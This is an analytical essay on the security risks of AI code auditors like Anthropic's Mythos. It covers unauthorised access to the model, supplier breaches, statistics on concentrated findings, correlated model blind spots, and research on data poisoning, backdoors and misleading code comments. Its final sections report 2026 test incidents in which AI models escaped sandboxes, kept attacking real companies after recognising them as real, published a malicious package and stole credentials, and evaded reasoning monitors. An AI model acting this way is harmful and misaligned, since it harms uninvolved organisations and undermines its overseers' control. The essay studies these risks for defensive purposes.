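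The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* draws a similar lesson about relying on vendors' systems instead of technical controls to restrict access. Anthropic had announced strict limits on who could use the model, but they were only as effective as the checks in a contractor's system.

The group reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for security work. Tom's Hardware reports that the group stuck to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid drawing Anthropic's attention. This seems to have worked for two weeks. In its first public statement, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it may have learned of the group from journalists, though it could also have known earlier and kept quiet.

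If the company had not noticed, it was probably monitoring what people asked more closely than who was asking. That would be a serious weakness for an auditor, because a spy with a stolen account could ask for the same kind of code review as an honest client and would be hard to detect from the requests alone.

No one has reported that the group stole any findings or copied the model's weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment. Using a model through someone else's account doesn't reveal what it found for other clients, because those findings are in separate databases and the model doesn't carry them from one client's session to the next. The group gained the ability to search for flaws but apparently didn't use it.

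Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reported in April that Anthropic was still investigating and that the contractor's identity was unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell how many people used the model, when Anthropic cut them off or whether the contractor's system contained anything more sensitive.

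David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen." He thought thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. By June the number of organisations had grown to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Lindner is probably right that more users mean more leaks. He also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess that no public evidence supports.

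The same reasoning applies to the six outside triage firms, whose staff, like HackerOne's, read reports of unfixed flaws as part of their job. But only a few people at each firm may need to see a given finding, so Anthropic can restrict access to findings more tightly than to a model that thousands of people use.

### A route through Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents again got in through a supplier, by exploiting flaws in business software that Anthropic uses. Cathedral has an interest in making its product look powerful, but *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access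 to its sales, human resources and IT systems.

AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists some of what the agents reached, including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also said the agents had not reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

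Agents that could read job offers still couldn't reach the weights, which is fairly reassuring about how Anthropic separates its systems. The response was also much faster than at SolarWinds, where the intruders went undiscovered for over a year. But Cathedral told Anthropic what it had done. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have moved more carefully, and Anthropic's monitoring might have caught less.

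The published list of what the agents didn't reach doesn't rule out that they saw information about unfixed flaws, though no report suggests that they did. The chat messages are a possible weak point because people who handle findings have to discuss them somewhere. An engineer who asks a colleague on Slack which maintainer to contact about the é flaw has put the name of the affected library in the company's business software. Chainguard's search of PHP suggests that even that message could be useful to an attacker.

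## How much damage a stolen collection could do

If every client kept its findings on its own servers, thieves would have to break into each client separately, but when one provider holds them all, a single break-in could expose everything. Centralising the findings therefore makes a catastrophic theft more likely, though it doesn't necessarily raise the average loss.

### One collection compared with a hundred

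Suppose 100 clients each keep a separate list of their own 50 unfixed flaws, for a total of 5,000. Thieves have a 2% chance of stealing any given list in a year, and one theft doesn't make another more likely. On average, they steal two lists a year, which together contain 100 flaws.

Suppose a provider keeps all 5,000 flaws in one collection, and thieves again have a 2% chance of stealing it. The average loss is 2% of 5,000, which is also 100 flaws a year.

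Individual years look very different, though. With separate lists, thieves steal at least one list in 87% of years, but the chance that they steal ten or more in the same year is about 1 in 29,000. With one collection, they get nothing in 98% of years and everything in the other 2%.

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year is from the average. For the separate lists it is √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 1.4 lists, which contain 70 flaws. For the single collection it is 5,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 700 flaws.

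| | 100 separate lists | One collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | 100 flaws | 100 flaws |
| Standard deviation | 70 flaws | 700 flaws |
| Chance of any theft in a year | 87% | 2% |
| Chance of losing all 5,000 in a year | Practically zero | 2% |
| Chance of losing all 5,000 at once within ten years | Practically zero | 18% |

Each bank faces the same risk under both arrangements, a 2% chance that its own flaws are exposed. The choice of arrangement matters more to people who depend on many of the clients. If thieves cripple one bank, its customers may be able to pay with a card from another, but not if thieves cripple every bank at the same time. A bank choosing a scanner has little reason to consider that wider harm.

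### Extra copies and better defences

A client of a hosted scanner usually keeps its own copies of the findings in tickets and spreadsheets, so a thief can steal a flaw from either place. If each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that neither is stolen is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%. The chance that a given flaw is stolen therefore rises from 2% to 3.96%, and the average loss rises from 100 flaws a year to 198.

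A better-defended provider adds less risk. If thieves had only a 0.5% chance of robbing it, each flaw would have a 2.49% chance of being exposed. The client's own copy alone carries a 2% chance, so the provider's defences can bring the total below 2% only if the client stops keeping a copy.

The provider is also a more attractive target. Suppose an ordinary client faces one serious attack a year, which succeeds one time in 50. The provider is ten times harder to break into, so an attack on it succeeds one time in 500. If its larger collection attracts 20 attacks a year, the provider's yearly chance of a theft is 3.9%, almost twice the client's. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company with excellent security could still be more likely than its clients to have its findings stolen.

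Flaws in shared code change the comparison in the provider's favour. Suppose ten of each client's 50 flaws are in libraries that all 100 clients use, like the é flaw in the payment library. A thief who steals any one client's list can use those ten flaws against every client. If each client keeps its own list, at least one list is stolen in 87% of years. If the provider holds the only copy, the ten flaws are stolen in 2% of years. If all 100 clients already have the same finding, another copy at the provider adds little risk.

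The provider's copy matters most when nobody else has one, as with the open-source findings that Anthropic hasn't yet reported to anyone.

### When one weakness exposes many clients

The calculation for separate lists assumed that the thefts were unrelated. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) explained why this assumption can fail. Nearly all personal computers then ran Windows and had the same flaws, so worms such as Slammer could spread from one to the next with little guesswork. Spare computers offered no protection if the same attack could reach them too. Its remedy was to use different kinds of systems. The trade group that published the report had long opposed Microsoft's market power, but the argument doesn't depend on which company is dominant.

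The clients' separate lists could share a weakness of this kind. If all 100 clients kept their findings in the same ticketing service, a flaw in that service could expose every list. The standard deviation of the yearly loss is 70 × √(1 + 99ρ), where ρ is the correlation between thefts from any two clients. The correlation is 0 if the thefts are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together.

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 70 flaws to about 230. If half of each client's 2% risk came from the shared ticketing service, the standard deviation would be about 495, and the chance of losing all 5,000 flaws in a year would be about 1%. Clients who moved their findings from an AI provider to one other company's product would gain much less than the first table suggests.

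Geer and colleagues also noted that a society can identify its few unique, valuable computers and concentrate its defences around them, which it can't do for millions of ordinary machines. This favours central storage, because a provider's collection is one of these unique targets. But if its defences fail, the thief gets flaws in software that runs on the ordinary machines.

Insurers face the same problem. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes failures that occur together inside one firm from those that occur together across many firms. A dishonest employee might damage many systems at only one firm, while a worm can hit thousands of firms at once. Correlation inside a firm affects whether that firm wants insurance. Correlation across firms affects the price, because the insurer may have to pay many claims at the same time.

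An AI provider breaks this pattern because one dishonest employee there could expose many firms. An insurer covering all 100 clients would expect the same average number of stolen flaws under either arrangement. But with one collection, it would need enough money to pay every client in the same year, so it would probably charge more.

Financial regulators have begun to consider this dependence on AI companies. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, notes that firms that rely on the same few AI models share a weakness that none of them can see or remove alone. Britain's financial authorities can set rules for suppliers whose failure would threaten the whole sector. Shelby focuses mainly on whether a bank could keep operating if its AI supplier failed. A bank could pass that test by switching to another scanner within hours, even if thieves still had the old scanner's findings.

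### Fixing thousands of flaws at once

So far a theft of 5,000 flaws has counted as exactly 100 times as bad as a theft of 50. The larger theft would probably be worse than that, because the people who fix flaws can only work so fast.

Suppose all 100 clients depend on the same group of maintainers, who can fix ten flaws a day. If a thief steals 50 flaws, the maintainers fix them all in five days. The average flaw stays open for two and a half days, for a total of 125 flaw-days of exposure. If the thief steals 5,000, the fixes take 500 days and the average flaw stays open for 250 days. The total is then 1.25 million flaw-days, or 10,000 times as many. In general, if maintainers fix *r* flaws a day, a theft of *N* flaws causes about *N*²/(2*r*) flaw-days of exposure.

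The two arrangements then no longer have the same average loss. Two small thefts a year cause about 250 flaw-days of exposure, if the maintainers finish dealing with one before the next begins. A 2% chance of the large theft means an average of 25,000 flaw-days a year.

Maintainers have been patching about three a day of the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software. Even if they worked ten times faster in an emergency, they would need eight or nine months to fix 8,000 flaws, the lower estimate of how many of the unreported candidate flaws are real.

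This calculation treats all flaws alike, although maintainers would fix the worst ones first. It also fits open-source software better than private code, because 100 companies with their own engineers can fix their flaws in parallel. Attackers have limits too. The SolarWinds attackers went after well under 1% of the networks they could have entered. AI agents may let attackers use more of what they steal, but AI also helps maintainers write fixes, so it is unclear which side would gain more time.

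### Rediscovery before AI auditors

A stolen list of flaws does less damage if the thief could easily have found them without it. This is the main objection to worrying about theft, and its strength depends on how often different people find the same flaw.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the US research organisation RAND, examined a private stock of more than 200 exploits from between 2002 and 2016 and checked whether anyone else had made the underlying flaws public. Others had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year, under 1% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. On average, a flaw could be expected to stay secret for 6.9 years.

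Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock*. They studied 2,679 flaws, almost all severe, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library. Of these, 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

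The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret stock of flaws with publicly known ones, and the stock's owners may have looked for flaws that ordinary researchers tend to miss. Herr and colleagues compared flaws that different people reported to the software's makers. Their count also leaves out most later discoveries, because few people report a flaw once a patch is available.

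Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* criticizes the RAND study for this, because people who object to governments keeping flaws secret worry most about hostile spies secretly finding the same flaws.

At RAND's rate, others would find and publish about 285 of the 5,000 stolen flaws within a year, and at the rate Herr and colleagues found, they would independently find about 635. By either estimate, the thief would learn of more than 4,300 flaws that nobody else was likely to report that year. When an honest researcher finds and reports one of the stolen flaws, the thief's copy becomes less useful because the report may lead to a fix.

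### Rediscovery with AI

These rates are probably too low now, at least for popular open-source software. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find a zero-day, build an exploit and use it. Several teams using AI auditors found the same PHP flaws that year.

The security company AISLE tested whether cheap models could find the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company gave eight small or inexpensive models one function from the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found the 17-year-old flaw in the function, including a model that cost only $0.11 per million tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The models did much worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating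 system. Only one explained it fully, and another labeled the code robust.

AISLE had made the search much easier by picking out the right function and explaining where its data came from. After a reader raised doubts, the company also gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one called it safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. A model that reports a flaw in both the broken and the repaired code hasn't shown that it understands the problem. The models also described possible attacks without having to build one that worked.

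AISLE then built a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that the scanner read about 35,000 files from FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, in ten hours. This scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the related tests cost less than $100 in total. The FreeBSD scan left hundreds of possible findings after automatic checks. The company looked closely at the top 30 to 40 and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. FreeBSD's security team was still assessing how serious that error was.

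In a separate test, AISLE ran the scanner on the file that contained the 17-year-old flaw. All six models found the flaw at least once in three attempts, and five never reported it in the repaired version. But AISLE already knew which file to check. It didn't show that its reviewers would have picked this finding out of hundreds, and it expects the scanner to miss many of the harder flaws its commercial system has found. AISLE also benefits from the conclusion that Anthropic's model isn't essential.

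These tests show that a cheap model can find some of the same flaws, but not how much two full collections would overlap. Some evidence suggests they could differ considerably. AISLE and Anthropic each received credit for three FreeBSD security notices in the same release cycle, and AISLE says Anthropic had not found or reported the flaws behind AISLE's three. But AISLE can't know what Anthropic found and didn't report. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes another replication, by the security company Vidoc, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

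OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, came much closer to Mythos Preview in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Both models almost always succeeded at the institute's longest self-contained security tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

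The models started with access to the simulated networks, which had no active defences. The tests also measured how well the two models could attack, but not whether they would find the same flaws in a piece of code. A thief with a strong model needs a stolen list of flaws less, but can also turn each finding on it into an attack more quickly.

### Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's public ledger of findings may be a less direct measure of rediscovery than it first seems. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in early September and either 1,654 or 1,670 in November (its article gives both numbers). Garrity interprets the increase as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

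But two copies of Anthropic's own model can also report the same flaw. One might describe the é flaw in the file that checks the name's length, and the other in the file that copies the name into memory. These two findings about one mistake are not evidence of what outsiders know.

Herr and colleagues corrected this kind of error in their own study. Their first version counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had produced by itself. After they removed these and rechecked the records, the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

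The sudden jump in duplicates in Anthropic's ledger looks more like a clean-up of old entries than 1,600 outside discoveries in two months. If outsiders found all 1,654 duplicates, about 23% of the ledger's entries would be rediscoveries, close to the 2017 figure for Android. The ledger would contain no evidence of rediscovery if all the duplicates came from Anthropic's own scans. Anthropic could settle this by labelling the two kinds of duplicate separately.

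Even if outsiders could find half of the 5,000 flaws in the example, a thief would gain 2,500 that outsiders couldn't find. The list would also save the thief work on the other half, because AISLE's reviewers had to sort through hundreds of possible findings to identify a few real ones.

### Stealing the model instead

A thief could also try to steal the model's weights. The weights don't contain a list of findings, but the thief could use them to search the same open-source code again, without the filters that a provider runs around its model. Repeated scans often produce different lists, so the thief's might differ from Anthropic's, but an attacker can use any serious flaw.

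Carlini and colleagues report that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If there were about 40 findings, each cost roughly $500. At that price, a search that produced as many candidates as Anthropic had in November would cost about $19 million. This is a very rough estimate, because the cost of a finding varies between projects and running a model tends to get cheaper over time. A government could easily afford it. A criminal group might instead spend $20,000 on one well-chosen program, if it could get enough specialised chips to run such a large model.

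The thief would still lack clients' private code and their notes on accepted risks. They would also have to do the triage that outside firms do for Anthropic, although they could confirm many flaws automatically by checking whether demonstration exploits crash a test program.

*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Schneier's website, suggests another limit. It argues that models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software, unless the attacker already knows the field. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it.

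| | Stolen findings | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time before an attack | Very short if a finding includes a working exploit | The thief has to search first |
| Flaws in private code | Included, if the thief takes clients' findings | Only if the thief also gets the code |
| How long they stay useful | Until clients install the fixes | As long as the model can find new flaws |
| What the provider can do | Help to fix the listed flaws | Search the same software and try to fix it first |

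A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. The exchanges it describes covered general reasoning and coding, not specifically finding flaws. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to general progress in coding and reasoning, so a good copy might gain some of those skills too.

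Outsiders can't judge with much confidence how well providers protect their weights. In May 2025 Anthropic began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Cathedral's agents didn't reach the weights in October 2026, according to Anthropic, but that was one brief intrusion. Their security also depends partly on the cloud companies that offer Anthropic's models.

A limit on outgoing data protects a leading model's weights because they probably take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, which would take a long time to copy through a slow connection. It would do much less to protect the findings. Even at 100 kilobytes each, 8,000 findings would take up less than a gigabyte, which a thief could carry out on a phone.

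## When the auditor's model is wrong, tampered with or acts on its own

An AI auditor can leave its clients exposed even if nobody steals its findings. If every client relies on the same model and the model overlooks one kind of flaw, that kind of flaw stays unfixed at all of them. An attacker who learns what the model tends to miss then knows what to look for in any client's software.

### When two auditors miss the same flaw

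Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and each of two auditors misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the flaws, or 40. But some flaws are harder to spot than others, and models learn from similar data, so the auditors' misses are probably correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the share that both miss is 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws both auditors miss | Share of the first auditor's misses that the second catches |
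|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 40% |
| 1 | 200 | None |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second auditor is still useful, but it leaves three times as many flaws undiscovered as a client who assumed independence would expect.

The same reasoning applies to repeated scans by one model. If the model missed flaws only by chance, at least one of 100 clients scanning the payment library would almost certainly find the é flaw. But if the model always confused characters with bytes, all 100 scans would miss it.

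Real models fall in between. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells its own code scanner, compares five identical scans by each model. The models found 158 known flaws at least once, and 134 of these appeared in all five scans. This suggests that a model's blind spots are fairly stable too. About half of the models' other findings appeared in only one scan, though some of these may have been false alarms.

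In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) scanned one company's code twice with each of 24 model set-ups. Depending on the set-up, a single scan found on average 68% to 91% of the security flaws that the two scans found together. A client can therefore find more flaws by scanning twice, but an attacker who runs the same model can also find flaws that the client's scan missed.

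### How far different models overlap

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes the hardest test so far. Kim, Lee and colleagues gave seven models the compiled machine code for 12 parts of the Windows kernel and tools for studying it, but no source code and no hint of where any flaws were. A finding counted only if the model's demonstration crashed a fresh copy of Windows.

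The models found 70 different flaws that still worked against a version of Windows released nine months later. Only 16 of these were found by more than one model. Models often missed flaws in code they had read. If each model's discoveries are counted separately, there were 110, and for 77 of them another model had already read the function containing the flaw but never reported a flaw there. In one case, all six other models had read the function early in their searches.

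Some of this difference is luck, because each model searched each part of Windows only once. When Kim and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol repeatedly with different tools, it found 76 more flaws that still worked, and 58 of them appeared in only one of its runs.

To measure what all the models missed, the researchers also compared old and new versions of Windows and identified 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. GPT-6 Sol found 37 of them. The other six models together cost about five times as much to run and found only 21 more, leaving 170 that no model found. OpenAI helped fund the study, and GPT-6 Sol also judged the reports, but human reviewers changed only 10 of its 334 verdicts in the main comparison.

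Galea Curmi and Wilde found much more overlap. Together, their 24 set-ups found 265 confirmed security flaws, of which only 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model. The best set-up found 60.4% of the total. More overlap is expected here because the scans covered only about 150 files, which the software had already picked out as suspicious, and many more models read them.

The 265 flaws include only those that at least one model found. Other parts of the study found 65 confirmed problems, including ordinary bugs, that none of these 48 scans reported.

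Models also discarded real flaws after finding them. Each model reviewed its own reports before submitting them, and overall this review removed about one in ten of the real flaws. A client who sees only the final list could not know that the auditor had found them.

*QuiLL* (2025) reports that GPT-4, LLaMA-3 and other older models tended to recognise the same publicly known flaws and to struggle with rare flaws unlike those in their training data. Models may therefore find the same familiar flaws but differ more when they search a large system for new ones.

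As models improve, their errors may also become more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The questions tested general knowledge, so the figures may not apply to code.

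*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, including how one allows for hard questions. A client whose flaw two auditors missed is exposed whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether buying a third auditor would help. A different model may catch a flaw that the first two missed because of a shared quirk, but it may still miss one that is hard to find.

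Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested independence more directly in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by running 48 AI-written versions of the same program on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Even so, taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

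*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that majority votes among programs achieved less than half of the improvement possible if the programs failed independently, and under 30% if one model wrote them all. Auditing has an advantage over majority voting because one auditor that finds the flaw is enough, provided that somebody reads its report.

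### Software unlike the training data

*Mythos Sets the World on Edge* predicts that models will do worst on software unlike their training data, such as the software in medical devices and industrial controls. It therefore argues that specialists in those fields should get access to the model, because an attacker with the same expertise could use it to search systems that Anthropic's own engineers don't know how to audit. The essay appeared before Anthropic extended Glasswing to suppliers of power, water and healthcare in June, which should have narrowed the gap.

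A test at Airbnb gives the essay some indirect support. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on flaws that the company had already found and fixed. When the models reviewed the code as it was before the fix, the best one found 69% of 49 flaws. When they reviewed the change that had introduced each flaw, the best one found 57% of 40.

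The researchers argue that public benchmarks don't cover the mistakes that matter most inside a given company, such as gaps in its own system for deciding who may see what. But they didn't run the same models on comparable open-source code, so the test doesn't show that unfamiliar code caused the misses. The test also included few flaws, so the true rate behind the 69% could plausibly be between 56% and 81%.

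The makers of specialised devices have one advantage over attackers, provided they audit their code. They have the source code, while an outsider often has only the finished program, without the names that programmers gave to its parts. When Kim and colleagues removed those names, GPT-6 Sol found 44 flaws instead of an average of 70. That result comes from a single round of tests, and the drop occurred only in the parts of Windows that handle files and disks.

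### Corrupted verdicts

Someone could also make the auditor wrong on purpose. Models learn partly from text that anyone can publish online, so an attacker may be able to plant material that trains a hidden behavior into a model. The auditor might then work normally for most clients but miss one type of flaw in certain projects.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed no more planted documents than the smaller ones, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted behaviour survived later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that ordinary tests of ability did not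 reveal it.

These models are far smaller than the leading auditors are likely to be. Hu and colleagues also planted a harmful action rather than a blind spot, so their experiment doesn't show that someone could make an auditor ignore a particular flaw. Still, the experiment shows why a provider can't rule out tampering just because its model scores well on a standard test.

Changing what the auditor reads alongside the code is easier than changing the model. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different descriptions of the task, the author or an earlier check. The wording of the task shifted the models' verdicts most, by an average of 33%. An earlier check's result shifted them by 24% and the author's reputation by 18%. Alarming descriptions made the models more likely to call any code vulnerable, often without identifying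 the actual mistake, and didn't make them better at finding flaws.

False reassurance seems to be more dangerous to an AI audit than a false alarm. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran 16,572 audits with 11 model set-ups, using pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. Some audits included a note falsely claiming that a safety check was present, which lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Others included a note falsely claiming that a check was missing, which never significantly lowered accuracy because the model looked for the check and found it.

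An honest programmer could mislead an auditor in the same way. He or she might write a comment in the payment library that the program has already checked the length of the name. The comment would be true, but the program counts characters when it should count bytes. A client's outdated notes on its threat model or dismissed findings could have a similar effect.

In a study by Thornton that Liu and Gao cite, however, misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models across 100 samples. Liu and Gao also gave their own models each function in isolation, while a full auditor can read the rest of the program and run it. A working exploit is hard to dismiss, but the auditor will only build one if it still suspects a flaw after reading the misleading comments.

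### Faulty patches

An auditor can also identify a flaw correctly but write a faulty fix. The earlier figure of about 20% for wrong patches that pass every automated check comes from a test of ten AI set-ups on 63 real crashes. According to the Internet Governance Project, the most common failure was a patch that removed the flaw but changed how the program normally behaved. A bank might notice this quickly if payments stopped working. It would be less likely to notice a patch that blocked the original attack but left the underlying flaw in place, because everything else would work as before.

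The researchers had to review all 630 patches by hand to find these errors. A provider that sends out thousands of patches would need many equally skilled reviewers who know the programs well.

Adding a second model may not make up for the first one's failures. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that, of 56 flaws given to 14 models, only two were fixed by exactly one model. These were older models with one attempt each, so current ones may complement each other better. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which generally favours replacing human reviewers with AI, concedes that a model may miss the same kind of mistake when reviewing code that it tends to make when writing it.

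Incomplete fixes reach users, as happened with PHP2Shell, so an attacker who planted a bad patch could make it look like a common mistake.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 models also attacked real companies without anyone intending it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to escape a sealed test and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations.

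In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but a configuration error by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public products.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional one. Over four runs, it took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It identified the company as real but continued the attack.

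Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was the security company's scanner mentioned earlier. Mythos 5 stole credentials there and used them to get further into that company's systems.

The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

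The models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had noticed the intrusion.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told that nothing was real. It changed its mind in September, after a longer investigation. By then it had found a fourth break-in that its first review had missed, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious.

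The September assessment attributes the incident to "biased reasoning" and recklessness. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. The research model's original decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most replays.

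In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models in the four incidents had tried to hide its actions, work with other models or pursue a goal beyond its task.

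Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as not real. This resembles Liu and Gao's finding about false reassurance.

Turning off internet access would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it isn't a complete solution. OpenAI's models found their own way out, and a model may also need to be online for its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

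Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. Auditing is a borderline case because the auditor has to build a working attack, though only against a copy of the program in a sealed container. But the test environments were also supposed to be sealed, and Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August.

An auditor that got out in the same way could do more damage if it had access to a collection of findings. The models in Anthropic's incidents had to search for weak passwords and other easy openings, and Mythos 5 reached the security company only because the company's scanner happened to install the package. With the findings, a model would already have ways to attack well-defended software, and the targets might have no patch to install.

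No collection of findings leaked in any of these incidents. Anthropic ran its tests on separate computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data, so the configuration error let the models reach the internet but not the findings stored in those systems.

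## What a provider or government can do with the knowledge without a break-in

Some of Anthropic's staff can access the findings that the models couldn't reach, because their work requires it. The company also decides which software to scan, whom to tell about a flaw, and when to tell them. A government may try to influence these decisions or obtain the findings.

### Who gets help first

A provider that found the é flaw in the payment library could report it today or leave it among thousands of unreported candidates. It could tell only the maintainers, or also warn a few large banks, which could then block names with unusual characters until the fix arrived. Shops that weren't warned would stay exposed. Someone has to decide who gets a selective warning, even when there are good reasons to give one, as there were when PHP's developers gave vendors early notice.

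For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which infrastructure to defend first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, objects that a private company made this choice by itself. If the company overlooked a flaw in a hospital's software, patients who had no say in the choice would suffer. The essay calls for independent audits and for companies to publish overall performance figures, such as how often the model raises false alarms.

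Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* discusses organisations without early access, including schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford strong defences. It predicts that many of them will move to services run by the few companies that have it, which would concentrate responsibility further. European governments had little access at first and asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

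This criticism is weaker for widely used software. A hospital outside Glasswing still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, as long as it installs the update. Schneier and Lie accept that starting with the largest vendors was sensible for this reason. Their objection is stronger for software that few others use, such as the program that controls one maker's medical device, because other companies' audits won't lead to fixes for it.

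The main argument for restricted access is that it gave defenders time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, note that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used the private model to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. They think defenders might have needed only a few weeks. Glasswing partners had found 129,000 verified flaws by July, which suggests that they used their head start, though this figure doesn't show how many flaws were fixed.

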